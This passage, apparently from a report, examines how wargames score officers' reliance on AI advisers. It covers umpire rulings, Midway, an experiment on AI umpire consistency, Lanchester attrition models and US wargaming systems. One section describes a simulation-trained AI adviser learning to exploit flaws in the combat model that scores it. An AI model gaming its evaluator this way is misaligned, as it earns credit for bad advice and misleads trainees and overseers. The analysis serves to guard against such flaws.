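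Even when the problem is familiar, the umpire in some games deliberately picks the result that makes the players face whatever the sponsor wants them to work on. If the day is meant for practising withdrawal under fire, the crossing will fail however good the plan was. That is a reasonable way to teach withdrawals, but an instructor who then marks the officer down for following the AI system's advice to cross is penalising her for a result chosen to suit the lesson.

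An umpire's decisions can also distort the record of what the players did. Burns and colleagues summarise a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly about American Cold War wargames, including a rare one in which players used nuclear weapons. The team playing the Soviet Union had drafted a strike order as a contingency but never got the chance to give it. An audience member suggested that the umpires should have asked the team whether it wanted to go ahead, because drafting a contingent order is much easier than giving one. In a game with an AI adviser, an officer might write that she will switch to the AI system's preferred site if the bridge is lost. If the umpire carries out the switch without asking her, the log will record that she followed advice she might have rejected at the time.

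### When there is nothing to calculate with

Defenders of expert judgement reply that there is often no alternative. Mouat's slides put politics, morale, influence and cyber operations in a class of "unmeasurable" engagements, where human nature or a lack of data matters more than weapons performance. An umpire can't avoid the problem by leaving morale out, because that amounts to ruling that morale has no effect. Turnitsa adds that free adjudication can cover situations that a rulebook's writers did not foresee.

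Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, made the most developed case for matrix-style debate at the Naval War College forum. He recommends it when there are few players and the subject is so new that nobody knows which numbers a model would need. Experts contribute what they know, challenge one another openly and compromise on a plausible result. Sepinsky thinks the result deserves more confidence when there are more experts and they know more about the subject. He also argues that better combat models would not make wargames much more accurate, because the largest source of error is that players cannot predict what they themselves would do in a real crisis.

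This is a good defence of wargames meant to produce a shared story, but a weaker defence of scoring. A reliance score measures a choice the officer made in the exercise, so it does not depend so heavily on predicting her behaviour in a real war. It does depend on whether the umpire was right about the crossing, which Sepinsky is willing to leave approximate. Compromise also hides differences between experts' initial estimates, which the estimative method preserves. Once a group has talked its way to 60 percent, nobody can tell whether they all started near 60 or whether half started at 30 and the other half at 90.

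The people who make these rulings do not usually present them as predictions. Participants at the forum agreed that adjudication should create plausible outcomes that let the players continue planning. Pellegrino warned against concentrating on the umpires' output instead of the players' decisions. He also said that experts disagree because each applies a private set of rules built from personal experience, which varies widely. Much of that experience comes from peacetime, and he doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel an attack by 20 bombers at sea.

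### The Midway rehearsal

The best-known story about an umpire's ruling involves bombers and ships in a Japanese wargame from early May 1942. Commanders aboard the battleship *Yamato* were rehearsing their plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet commander, ran the game and served as chief umpire.

The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by the museum's curator Rob Doane, describes what happened next. The player commanding the American side sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki thought this was ludicrous and cut the number to three, so the *Akagi* survived. The *Kaga* was still counted as sunk but reappeared in a later game about the next operation.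 A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day of the real battle.

Most people who tell this story conclude that a senior officer ignored a warning because he did not like it. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's history office, tells a version of this kind in *H-006-1*. In that version, the officer playing the Americans does exactly what the American commander later did, with similar results, but the umpire rules his actions "impossible" and reverses the Japanese losses. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whom Doane quotes, call the rehearsal "four days of scripted silliness".

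Doane gives two reasons for caution. The first is that nine hits were probably too many. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude, much as in the game, and hit nothing, so even the three hits that Ugaki allowed were too many. High-altitude bombers could not hit ships that were manoeuvring at speed. The carriers were lost to dive bombers instead.

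The second is that the story has only one source. Fuchida Mitsuo, an air group commander who attended the rehearsal, published it in 1951 in a book that criticised Japan's wartime leaders. No records of the game survive, and historians have found that Fuchida misreported other events, including some in the battle.

A wargame result can match the real one in the final count and still be wrong about the decision being scored. Suppose an AI system had advised the Japanese to stay out of range of Midway's bombers, and an officer had overridden it. By the original dice roll, he was badly wrong, and by Ugaki's ruling, less so. The real bombers' results suggest that the danger the system had warned about was slight. But an instructor who looked only at the number of carriers lost in June would mark the officer wrong, because the carriers did sink.

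The episode also shows why an umpire should write down his reasons. If Fuchida is right, Ugaki changed the result because he did not believe the Americans would be so aggressive and trusted the carriers to defend themselves. Ugaki could have had Doane's better reason, that high-altitude bombing was inaccurate, but no document shows that he did. He was also a poor choice of umpire, since he was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan the game was supposed to test. He may have made a defensible ruling for bad reasons, but nobody can check without a record of them.

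### The same action, judged again

Epstein's experiment with AI umpires measures how often rulings change when somebody else makes them or when the same umpire makes them again, which stories like Midway cannot show.

His 378 actions came from a matrix-style exercise about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the AI laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, took actions over six turns. The actions followed a fixed script, so no player reacted to a ruling. Each action came with the player's own estimate of its chance of success and a list of points for and against.

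Under the exercise's rulebook, the player's estimate sets the target for a 20-sided die. The arguments can raise or lower the roll by up to 3, and the player's resources can also change it. In one example, a player claims a 60 percent chance, which gives a target of 9. The die shows 10, the rules add 2, and the action succeeds with a total of 12. Epstein then gave the same action and the same roll to an AI umpire that could set its own target. It chose a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

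He repeated this for all 378 actions under four methods. The single umpires were the AI models Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Who sets the odds | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook | Outcomes that change when the same AI judges again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | None | None |
| Semi-rigid | One AI, which may adjust the rulebook's odds within limits | About 5% | 2.9% (Opus), 6.1% (Gemini) |
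| Free | One AI, without a starting point from the rulebook | About 12% | 15.9% (Opus), 13.5% (Gemini) |
| Panel | The median of four AI systems that rule freely | 10.6% | Not measured |

Free and semi-rigid umpires had the same information, so the difference in stability comes from the rulebook's starting point. The semi-rigid umpires did not simply copy the rulebook, though. Opus kept the rulebook's target in only 16.4 percent of rulings, yet it was more consistent than Gemini, which kept the target in 92.9 percent.

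Replacing one AI umpire with the other changed 7.7 percent of outcomes under semi-rigid rules and 17.5 percent under free judgement. Most of these changes came from the umpires' own inconsistency. Two equally inconsistent umpires with no underlying difference in judgement would still disagree in about 4.4 and 14.7 percent of cases, respectively. The remaining gap is about 3 percentage points under either method, and Epstein cautions that nine games are too few to confirm it. For an instructor who uses free rulings, asking a different AI for a second opinion would therefore change only slightly more marks than asking the first AI again.

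These figures understate how much the umpires' estimates moved, because a change in the odds affects an outcome only if it moves the target past the number rolled. When Epstein swapped the AI under free judgement, the estimated chance of success moved by about 20 percentage points on average. Grading officers on the odds instead of the outcomes would therefore not remove the problem. If the second umpire rated the dawn river crossing at 50 percent instead of 70, and the crossing after dark at 60 percent instead of 40, their order would reverse and the AI adviser's good recommendation would become a bad one.

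Epstein also found that the action itself accounted for only 34 percent of the variation in the odds. The choice of method, the choice of AI and the interaction between them accounted for less than 7 percent, and he could identify no pattern in the rest. In a fair examination, most of the variation should come from the thing being examined.

### Why a panel did not help as much as expected

Epstein's panel of AI umpires combined Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. It reversed the rulebook's result 40 times, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Removing any one member and recalculating the median changed 3.8 percent of outcomes, so no single AI dominated. Epstein did not run the whole panel a second time, so nobody knows whether it is more consistent than one umpire.

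Disagreement among the panel's members did not show which rulings were doubtful, though he had expected it to. Mouat treats a wide spread of cards as informative, and it seems natural that outcomes would be fragile where members disagree. The panel departed from the rulebook in 9.1 percent of cases where its members were close together and in 10.5 percent where they were far apart, and the correlation between spread and changed outcomes was 0.02. An instructor could not have used the spread to decide which of a trainee's marks to check.

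The spread did not predict disagreement with the rulebook, but the rulebook may have been wrong in many of those cases. The result does not show whether the spread predicts errors, or rulings that the panel itself would reverse. AI systems may also be unusually bad at signalling doubt. The panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human participants might answer "not sure" more often.

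On one action, the four AI systems on the panel set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12. They also added different bonuses to the roll, which made the chances of success 50, 65, 65 and 75 percent. The targets alone exaggerate how much the systems disagreed. Anyone who compares umpires should therefore first convert their rulings into chances of success.

### How far the experiment reaches

Epstein's study measures how much rulings change. It has no human umpires, and it has no correct answers that would show whether the rulebook, a single AI or the panel was right about any of the 378 actions.

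There is some reason to doubt the rulebook, because it starts from the player's own claim, whereas the tables in a conventional rigid game rest on independent data. The scripted players claimed an average chance of 58.5 percent, and the rules' bonuses raised the average to 74.3 percent. Human trainees would soon notice that claiming 90 percent gets them a lower target than claiming 60. So the most repeatable method in the study would fail the independence test if an instructor used it to mark officers.

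The evidence also comes from a single exercise, in which the AI umpires saw less of the game than a human umpire normally would. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the originals, and the companies may have changed their models in between. Epstein discloses that he runs a consultancy that designs wargames and could benefit from wider interest in these methods. His central recommendation, that anyone who uses an AI judge should report how often it contradicts itself, does not depend on which rulings were right.

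There is even less evidence on how consistently human umpires rule. Burns and colleagues give no figures for how often two experts would rule the same way on the same engagement, though they report that experts at the Naval War College argue with one another and with the players. Human umpires might be more consistent than Epstein's AI systems because they know the whole game and can remember why they ruled as they did, but fatigue and concern for their careers could also affect their rulings.

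Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of his actions without seeing the AI's decisions. He describes this as his programme's only test of whether rulings are right, but two experts can agree and both be wrong. The sample is also small. If the two agreed on 34 of the 40, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 93 percent. At 71 percent, nearly three in ten of an officer's outcomes would depend on which of the two was umpiring.

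## Computer-adjudicated games: repeatable results from disputed models

A combat model avoids disagreements between umpires because it always produces the same losses for a river crossing when given the same orders, enemy and random numbers. An officer cannot object that another umpire would have ruled in her favour, but she can still object that the model is wrong. Specialists in combat modelling have made that complaint for decades.

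### How a model turns orders into losses

In a computer-adjudicated game, operators enter the players' orders. The model then moves the forces, calculates who can see and shoot at whom, and deducts losses, fuel and ammunition. Some models track individual aircraft and vehicles and draw a random number for each shot. Others treat each formation as a single total and calculate its losses with equations that Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia worked out independently during the First World War. The best known of these, the square law, assumes aimed fire, so a side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it.

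Suppose the officer has 100 tanks across the river and faces 120 Red tanks. The AI system recommends attacking at once instead of waiting for more tanks to cross, and she follows the advice. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of Blue and Red tanks. Each Blue tank destroys *b* Red tanks an hour, and each Red tank destroys *r* Blue tanks an hour. The square law is then a pair of equations:

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*  and  d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

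If *r* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.015, Red's 120 tanks destroy 1.2 Blue tanks in the first hour, and Blue's 100 tanks destroy 1.5 Red tanks. The model subtracts these losses and repeats the calculation with the survivors. Blue has lost 1.2 percent of its force and Red 1.25 percent, so the force ratio has shifted slightly towards Blue, and it shifts further every hour.

There is a quicker way to find the winner. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *bB*² − *rR*² keeps the same value throughout the battle. If that value is positive at the start, Red runs out of tanks first. Blue therefore wins if

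*b* × 100² > *r* × 120²,  which means  *b*/*r* > 1.44

Red has 1.2 times as many tanks, so each Blue tank has to be 1.44 (1.2 squared) times as effective as each Red one. The table shows the results above and below that threshold, both in a fight to the finish and in the more realistic case where a side withdraws after losing 30 percent of its tanks.

| Blue's effectiveness per tank, relative to Red's | Fight to the finish | Withdrawal at 30 percent losses |
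|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Red wins with 20 tanks left | Blue withdraws with 70 tanks; Red has 85 |
| 1.5 | Blue wins with 20 tanks left | Red withdraws with 84 tanks; Blue has 71 |

An instructor who marks by who won would record over-reliance at 1.4 and appropriate reliance at 1.5, even before considering whether waiting would have been better. Yet when the sides withdraw at 30 percent, each side's losses differ by little more than one tank between the two battles. A mark based on losses would be much more stable than one based on victory.

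The input itself is hard to estimate, because a single ratio has to represent the guns, the armour, the crews' training, the ground and whether the enemy has dug in. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper on military models for the research organisation RAND, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) observe that modellers may not know some of the key values before a battle, and that models are therefore sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at predicting it.

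### The choice of equation

The square law has two main alternatives. The linear law represents unaimed fire into an area, where a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how many targets they could hit. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

A modeller might estimate the tanks' effectiveness from an earlier fight between equal forces, in which Red at first lost 1.4 tanks for every tank Blue lost. All three laws can reproduce the start of that fight, but they predict different results when the same Blue tanks meet a larger force and both sides withdraw after losing the same share of their tanks.

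| Law | A side's losses are proportional to | Ratio Blue needs against 120 tanks | Winner if the ratio is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | The enemy's numbers | 1.44 | Red |
| Linear | Both sides' numbers multiplied together | 1.2 | Blue |
| Logarithmic | Its own numbers | 1.0 | Blue |

The officer's mark would therefore depend on an equation that she never saw and that somebody else chose, perhaps years earlier.

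### Kursk and the Ardennes

Historical battles could show which equation is right, but only with daily figures for both sides' strengths and losses. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, writes that analysts had seldom tested the equations because such records are very rare. The square law owes much of its popularity to a 1954 study that matched it to figures from Iwo Jima. Stymfal (2022), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, writes that it has been the default for large modern battles since then, and that hardly anyone has tried other equations on the same data.

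Detailed databases later became available on the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and January 1945 and on the 1943 German–Soviet battle of Kursk. Analysts of the Ardennes data disagreed. Bracken used ten days of the campaign and favoured the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

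Two later studies compared all three laws. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used both databases. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) counted only the forces actually fighting each day. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports each law's fit as a value of R², the share of the variation in losses that the equation accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

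| Data | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, numbers of soldiers (Lucas and Turkes) | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined (Lucas and Turkes) | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| Kursk, either measure (Lucas and Turkes) | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Kursk, forces fighting that day (Lucas and Dinges) | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
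| Kursk, split into four phases (Lucas and Dinges) | About 0.8 | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |

Using the average losses for each phase, without any equation, also gave an R² of 0.8, so the same score is weak evidence for Lanchester. The four phases describe what the Germans were doing: attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending against a counterattack or withdrawing. For the officer at the river, this suggests that whether Red has had time to dig in may matter more than whether it has 100 tanks or 120.

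Pincombe and colleagues also ran their own test of the square law on Kursk. If the law held, the Soviet share of losses should have fallen on days when the Soviets had a larger share of the troops. It rose instead, with a correlation of 0.70. Commanders may send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, so that expected losses determine troop numbers, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result. They also point to a more basic problem with counting soldiers. From the fourth day of the battle to the fourteenth, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in action. When they multiplied Soviet troop numbers by German ammunition fired instead of by German soldiers, the result had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses.

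These results do not rule out the square law for a short clash between a hundred or so tanks in the open. Kursk and the Ardennes were campaigns that lasted weeks, and Stymfal thinks the law may work when forces are concentrated. Lucas and Turkes conclude that the choice of law doesn't matter much, because all of them give about the same result with the right coefficients. But modellers can choose the right coefficients only for a battle whose losses they already know. For the officer's battle they have to take coefficients from elsewhere, and then the three laws can predict different winners. None of the fits is nearly precise enough to tell a ratio of 1.4 from one of 1.5.

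Tests of whole combat models are even rarer. A US Army campaign model called CEM was compared with the Ardennes data, and the Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) describes that comparison as one of the few real validations outside the institute's own work. The Army agency that used CEM has since dropped it.

### The base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal were sceptical of defending modern models on the grounds that many simulate individual weapons and do not need Lanchester's equations for whole armies. More detail means more uncertain inputs. Sponsors still preferred detailed models, even though Davis and Blumenthal write that these often produced loss rates far higher than any in history.

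They complained more broadly that the US Department of Defense spent heavily on computers and networks for wargames and very little on checking whether the models were right. Military organisations accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, or because its results matched the impressions of the most senior officer involved. Neither criterion requires evidence about combat, so an error could persist each time the organisation replaced its software.

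Two of their examples concern training. Some large exercises used maps divided into hexagons, each with one average type of terrain, and officers "learned" that certain regions were impenetrable when they were not. In other games, officers "learned" that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little weight to surprise, speed and flank attacks. Suppose an AI system recommends a surprise attack by a smaller force. In such a game the attack fails, and the instructor tells the officer who trusted the advice that she relied too much on the system. If she learns from this feedback, she will be slower to accept similar good advice in a real war.

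This criticism is 35 years old, and Davis and Blumenthal acknowledged at the time that new programmes had begun to address some of it. *Combat Modeling Issues*, a later paper by Davis, Blumenthal and Donald Gaver on the next generation of models, reported that discussions had still not converged and that people too often argued about labels such as "Lanchester models". Some gaps remain. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Studies and Analysis division of the US Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI personas of commanders might help.

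### When a stronger force does worse

The models can be unreliable at ranking options as well as at predicting losses. Modellers often claim that their models can rank options even if they cannot predict losses. Reliable rankings would be enough for a reliance score, since the instructor only needs to know whether attacking was better than waiting.

In a simple case, Blue and Red tanks are equally effective and Red has 80. The model's Red commander will send 60 more from reserve if Blue attacks with over 120. Under the square law, 115 Blue tanks beat the 80 and finish with about 83. With 125 tanks, Blue triggers the reserve, faces 140 and loses. If the AI system had recommended waiting for ten more tanks, the instructor would mark that advice wrong.

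A real enemy might well behave like this, so one such reversal isn't necessarily a mistake in the model, but widespread reversals are a problem. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991), RAND researchers studied a simple combat model in which each side decided whether to reinforce based on the state of the battle. They found that extra strength could make a side's result worse across much of the model, and they linked these reversals to mathematical chaos, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different endings. They also showed that larger and more complex models can have the same problem.

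The 1997 journal version of *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* sets out a condition that a model must meet to show which of two options is better. Each addition to a side's combat power must lead to a result at least as good for that side as before. An instructor can look for violations by running the same decision with a few more tanks and a few fewer. If the winner changes back and forth, the model gives no usable ranking for that decision.

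### Running both branches

Despite these weaknesses, computer adjudication has an advantage no human umpire can match, because the instructor can save the game at the moment of decision and play both options as many times as he likes. Modern software is fast enough for this. Burns and colleagues describe a campaign model, STORM, that can simulate 30 days of ground combat between ten brigades a side within seconds.

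Suppose the instructor runs each river crossing 200 times. The dawn crossing succeeds in 124 runs, or 62 percent, and the crossing after dark in 96, or 48 percent. The gap is 14 percentage points. Each percentage would vary somewhat if he ran another 200, and the standard error measures how much the gap typically varies as a result:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 points

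The gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. A range of two standard errors on either side puts the true gap between about 4 and 24 points. The instructor can say with some confidence that, in this model, the AI system was right to recommend dawn, although he can't say how much better dawn was.

With only 20 runs of each crossing, the standard error would be about 16 points, which is larger than the gap. The crossing after dark would come out ahead in roughly one such set of runs in seven, and the two would tie in about one in twelve. The table shows how the number of runs changes what the instructor can conclude if the true success rates are 62 and 48 percent.

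| Runs of each branch | Standard error of the gap | Is a 14-point gap convincing? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 points | No |
| 100 | 7 points | Barely |
| 200 | 5 points | Yes |
| 800 | 2.5 points | Yes, and so would be a gap of 5 points |

Detecting small gaps between options takes many runs, but small gaps also matter less. An officer who picks an option that is 2 points worse has hardly made a mistake, and an instructor could reasonably leave that decision out of the officer's score.

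The officer cannot make the next 30 decisions in each of 400 replays, so software has to make them. Davis and Blumenthal distinguish interactive simulations, which stop for human decisions, from closed ones, which run to the end by themselves, and they mention models that can do either if software takes the players' place. The replays then show which crossing works better under the software's command. If the dawn crossing depends on a quick reaction to a Red counterattack, and the software reacts slowly, the model may rank the crossings differently than it would with this officer in command.

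Adding random events to a model may not smooth out the reversals that the RAND researchers found. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, showed that both the amount of randomness and where a modeller puts it can change the results substantially. For example, a modeller could reasonably randomise either the delay to the bridge or the accuracy of the enemy's guns, but the two choices may favour different crossings.

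Repetition reduces only the error that comes from chance. If Blue's tanks should have a ratio of 1.5 and the model uses 1.4, running it 10,000 times will produce a precise but wrong answer.

Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, found errors of this kind when he turned his board game about military supply into a computer simulation and ran 1,000 campaigns. His first version measured supply routes in straight lines, as if lorries could drive through mountains. Later versions produced "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times* (Chretien, 2026), he says he learned more from these errors than from the final tables of who won.

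He found them because the results looked absurd to someone who knew the subject. Repeated runs are a good way to search for faults if an expert examines individual games as well as the percentages. But his method would miss an error that produced plausible results, and he was not trying to predict a real war. An instructor could also repeat both branches with every defensible value of the disputed inputs. If dawn is the better choice at both 1.3 and 1.6, the argument about 1.4 and 1.5 no longer affects the officer's mark.

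### An adviser that learned from the umpire's model

AI planning systems have few real battles to learn from, so developers can train them on simulated ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions in a simulation and learns to favour those that score well. If an instructor uses the same simulation to judge the system's advice, the ruling is not independent of the system.

In the simplest version, the adviser needs no training. Suppose it runs both crossings 200 times in the combat model and recommends the one that succeeds more often. The instructor then checks the advice by running both 200 times in the same model. Apart from an occasional difference due to chance, the advice will always be scored as right, and officers will learn from the scores never to override it.

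A trained adviser can also learn the model's mistakes. With Chretien's straight-line supply routes, for example, a brigade on the far side of a mountain range is easy to supply, so an adviser trained on that simulation would learn to send brigades there. One officer follows the recommendation, and the simulation delivers her fuel over the mountains. Another sees on the map that there is no road and overrides the system. His brigade takes the longer valley route and arrives late. The instructor marks the first officer right and the second wrong, although in a real campaign the first brigade would have run out of fuel.

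Searches found no documented case of an AI adviser exploiting a flaw in a military combat model, so the risk is inferred from how the training works. The closest example is a 30-game tournament that Burns and colleagues describe. An expert wargamer played against a human who received AI recommendations, and STORM calculated the results. In the first turn, the expert lost 94 aircraft and the player with AI advice lost one. Burns and colleagues do not say how the adviser was built or how the other games ended, but they mention that software for training AI agents can send orders directly to STORM. This lopsided result might come from excellent advice, a poor decision by the expert or a quirk of the model. Finding out would require examining how the aircraft were lost and whether the same thing could happen outside the simulation.

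Judging the advice with a different model would help, but the two models may be less independent than they look. STORM calculates ground losses with coefficients that analysts derive from the results of a more detailed model. If the detailed model exaggerates the range of an anti-tank missile, the error will carry over into STORM's results. An adviser trained on one model and scored with the other would still get credit for relying on the exaggerated range.

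### What the armed forces use now

American wargames increasingly rely on models for adjudication, and public accounts of them cover speed much more than accuracy. In *Wargaming continues to evolve as a valuable resource for the U.S. Navy* (Coghill, 2024), Navy analysts describe a game at the Naval War College in October 2023, where they evaluated 30 to 40 situations. One analyst says that modelling adds "fidelity, reliability and repeatability". Another says that it shows commanders what will most likely happen. At one point senior officials asked the team to build a new model on the spot to test a possible solution. The team would have had no time to compare such a model with real engagements before it influenced the game.

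The college has since held Global 21, its largest wargame, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes how the college used a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard. Their role was limited to helping adjudicators work out whether forces could find, fix and track some of the ships.

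People kept making decisions while the models ran. Adjudicators could respond to simulated events using the players' orders and plans, and a few players served as "Battle Watch" officers, who made any tactical decisions that came up. This makes the game more realistic but complicates branch replay. To run the same decision 200 times, organisers would need either 200 sets of Battle Watch decisions or software to replace those officers. Scoring by outcome would also penalise an officer whose choice failed because a Battle Watch officer reacted badly.

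Compton and colleagues say that the modelling increased the accuracy of combat outcomes. They also describe staff checking the models' outputs and resolving unexpected results between moves. Such checks can catch obvious errors, such as a ship in the wrong ocean, but establishing that the model gives the right probability of finding a ship would require comparing it with exercises or real operations.

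**WarMatrix**, the US Air Force's new wargaming system, was first used operationally in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. The Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports more than 150 participants, "repeatable adjudication" and outcomes based on physics, with human judgement still central. In its briefing slides, *WarMatrix*, the Air Force promises "100% Engagement Adjudication" with outcomes generated by AFSIM, an existing military simulation framework. It lists students among the intended users and says the system cut the time needed to develop wargames and plans by 70 to 80 percent. The slides do not state how often AFSIM's outcomes match real ones.

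The slides also show a module that uses reinforcement learning and game theory to generate courses of action, connected to the same hub as the simulations. They don't show which simulation the module learns from, so it isn't certain that the adviser and the umpire share a model. A system like the one on the Air Force's published wish list could combine the two roles. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025), the Air Force wanted simulations that run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, pause at key moments and show commanders results from millions of possible branches. A commander who then chose the best branch would be following advice that the same simulation had already scored as correct.

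The U.S. Air Force's original request to industry, the *RFI* (2025), has a requirement headed "Physics-Based Validation", which says the system must use "existing service-approved tools to provide authoritative assessments" of engagements and logistics. This treats results as valid because the Air Force has approved the tools that produce them. Davis and Blumenthal warned against this confusion between approval and validation in 1991. The request also calls for a full log of adjudication and a way for people to override the rulings, which are more useful for scoring. The Air Force announced in April 2026 that it did not intend to follow the request with a call for proposals.

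The Marine Corps scheduled **Mindgame**, an online tournament, to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Marines and other applicants play against an AI opponent in the commercial simulation Command Professional Edition. The company Strategy Robot built the opponent, which adapts its plans during the game instead of following a script. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that players also get a review tool based on a language model, which uses data from their games to discuss their strengths and weaknesses.

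This is close to scored feedback on decisions, but not on reliance, because the AI system plays the enemy and gives no advice during play. The review tool could still present the simulation's errors as lessons. If the software makes carriers too easy to sink, the tool may tell a player who loses one that he should have kept it further away. Harper's report does not describe how the organisers checked the simulation against real combat. That matters less in a voluntary tournament with prizes than it would in a graded course. The Marine Corps' *Road to the Commandant's Cup Wargaming Tournament* describes the Fight Club that hosts such games as "an extracurricular activity".

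The Marine Corps has been more explicit about validation in a separate programme to buy wargaming software. Taylor (2026), in *Wargaming Capability (WGC) Program Overview*, reports that the Corps cancelled its original product and is looking for a replacement. The new software must let the Corps open the model's "black box" for verification (checking whether the code does what its designers intended), validation (checking whether its results match reality) and accreditation (official approval for a particular use). An instructor who wanted to grade officers with the software would need it validated for the specific decisions in the course. The Corps has not yet chosen the software, so there are no results to examine.

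## Scenario assumptions, and how far game results match real events

Even with a perfect combat model, much of the officer's result would depend on whoever wrote the scenario. The game's rules determine the results of moves, for example by setting the chance that enemy guns hit a floating bridge. The scenario's writer chooses the starting assumptions, such as who is fighting, how much warning each side had, which allies will join and how the opponent behaves.

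Suppose a designer writes the river exercise assuming that the defenders expect no attack before the weekend. The AI system recommends crossing at dawn, the officer agrees, and the brigade surprises the enemy. Another designer uses the same map and rules but assumes that an enemy patrol spotted the bridging equipment overnight, so the bridge comes under fire at once. An instructor who marks by results would call the same advice right in one exercise and wrong in the other, although neither designer made a mistake.

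The first wargame Michael Kenwick played covered the early phases of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Ukraine War Game Reflection* (2024), he writes that the designers' assumptions determined which outcomes were most likely, and that those assumptions reflected American policymakers' worries about a limited Russian strike.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published an unusually full record of what happens when wargame designers keep the rules and change the assumptions. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The designers based some rules on past operations, such as the Normandy landings, and others on published weapons data.

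Their base case used the assumptions they thought most likely. The pessimistic cases changed one or more of these in China's favour, and the optimistic cases changed several in Taiwan's favour. In one of two extreme cases, Taiwan fought alone. In the other, called Ragnarok, Japan stayed neutral and China could keep American bombers out of the fight.

| Case | Runs | Results | US aircraft lost (average) | US ships lost (average) | Chinese ships lost (average) |
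|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 clear Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate leaning against China | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | 18 or 19 | 3 clear Chinese defeats, otherwise stalemates | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Optimistic | 2 | 2 clear Chinese defeats | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan alone | 1 | Chinese victory | None | None | 34 |
| Ragnarok | 1 | Chinese victory | Only those on Guam or carriers | 62, including 15 submarines | Not given |

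(The number of pessimistic runs is uncertain. Cancian and colleagues give both 18 and 19, but a total of 24 leaves room for at most 17, and they classify the results of only 15.)

In the games, China never won outright when Taiwan resisted, the United States intervened, and American aircraft could use bases in Japan. That finding held under many different assumptions, but it depended on political decisions in Washington and Tokyo that no combat model can calculate.

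The losses varied much more than the winner did. In the pessimistic runs, the United States lost between 90 and 774 aircraft, mainly because American teams chose different strategies. Some rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them on the ground. Losses also depended on whether the Chinese teams attacked bases in Japan, which they did in every pessimistic run but in only two of the three base runs. If an AI system had advised moving fighters to Japan early, a score based on losses would have depended partly on which Chinese team the officer faced.

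Some losses were nearly inevitable before anyone made a decision. The base case starts with two American carriers exposed off Okinawa, deployed there to deter China. The United States lost two carriers in each of the three base runs. An instructor should not blame an officer or her AI adviser for a deployment fixed by the scenario.

Even in this rule-based game, people had to judge the final result. Most runs covered about three weeks of a campaign that would last months, so the project staff decided whether each was a victory, a defeat or one of three kinds of stalemate.

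### A missile that may or may not hit ships

The United States has thousands of JASSM-ER missiles, which it built to hit targets on land. Cancian and colleagues could not establish from public sources whether these missiles would also work against moving ships by 2026. Their base case assumes the missiles have some ability to do so, and their pessimistic cases assume they have none.

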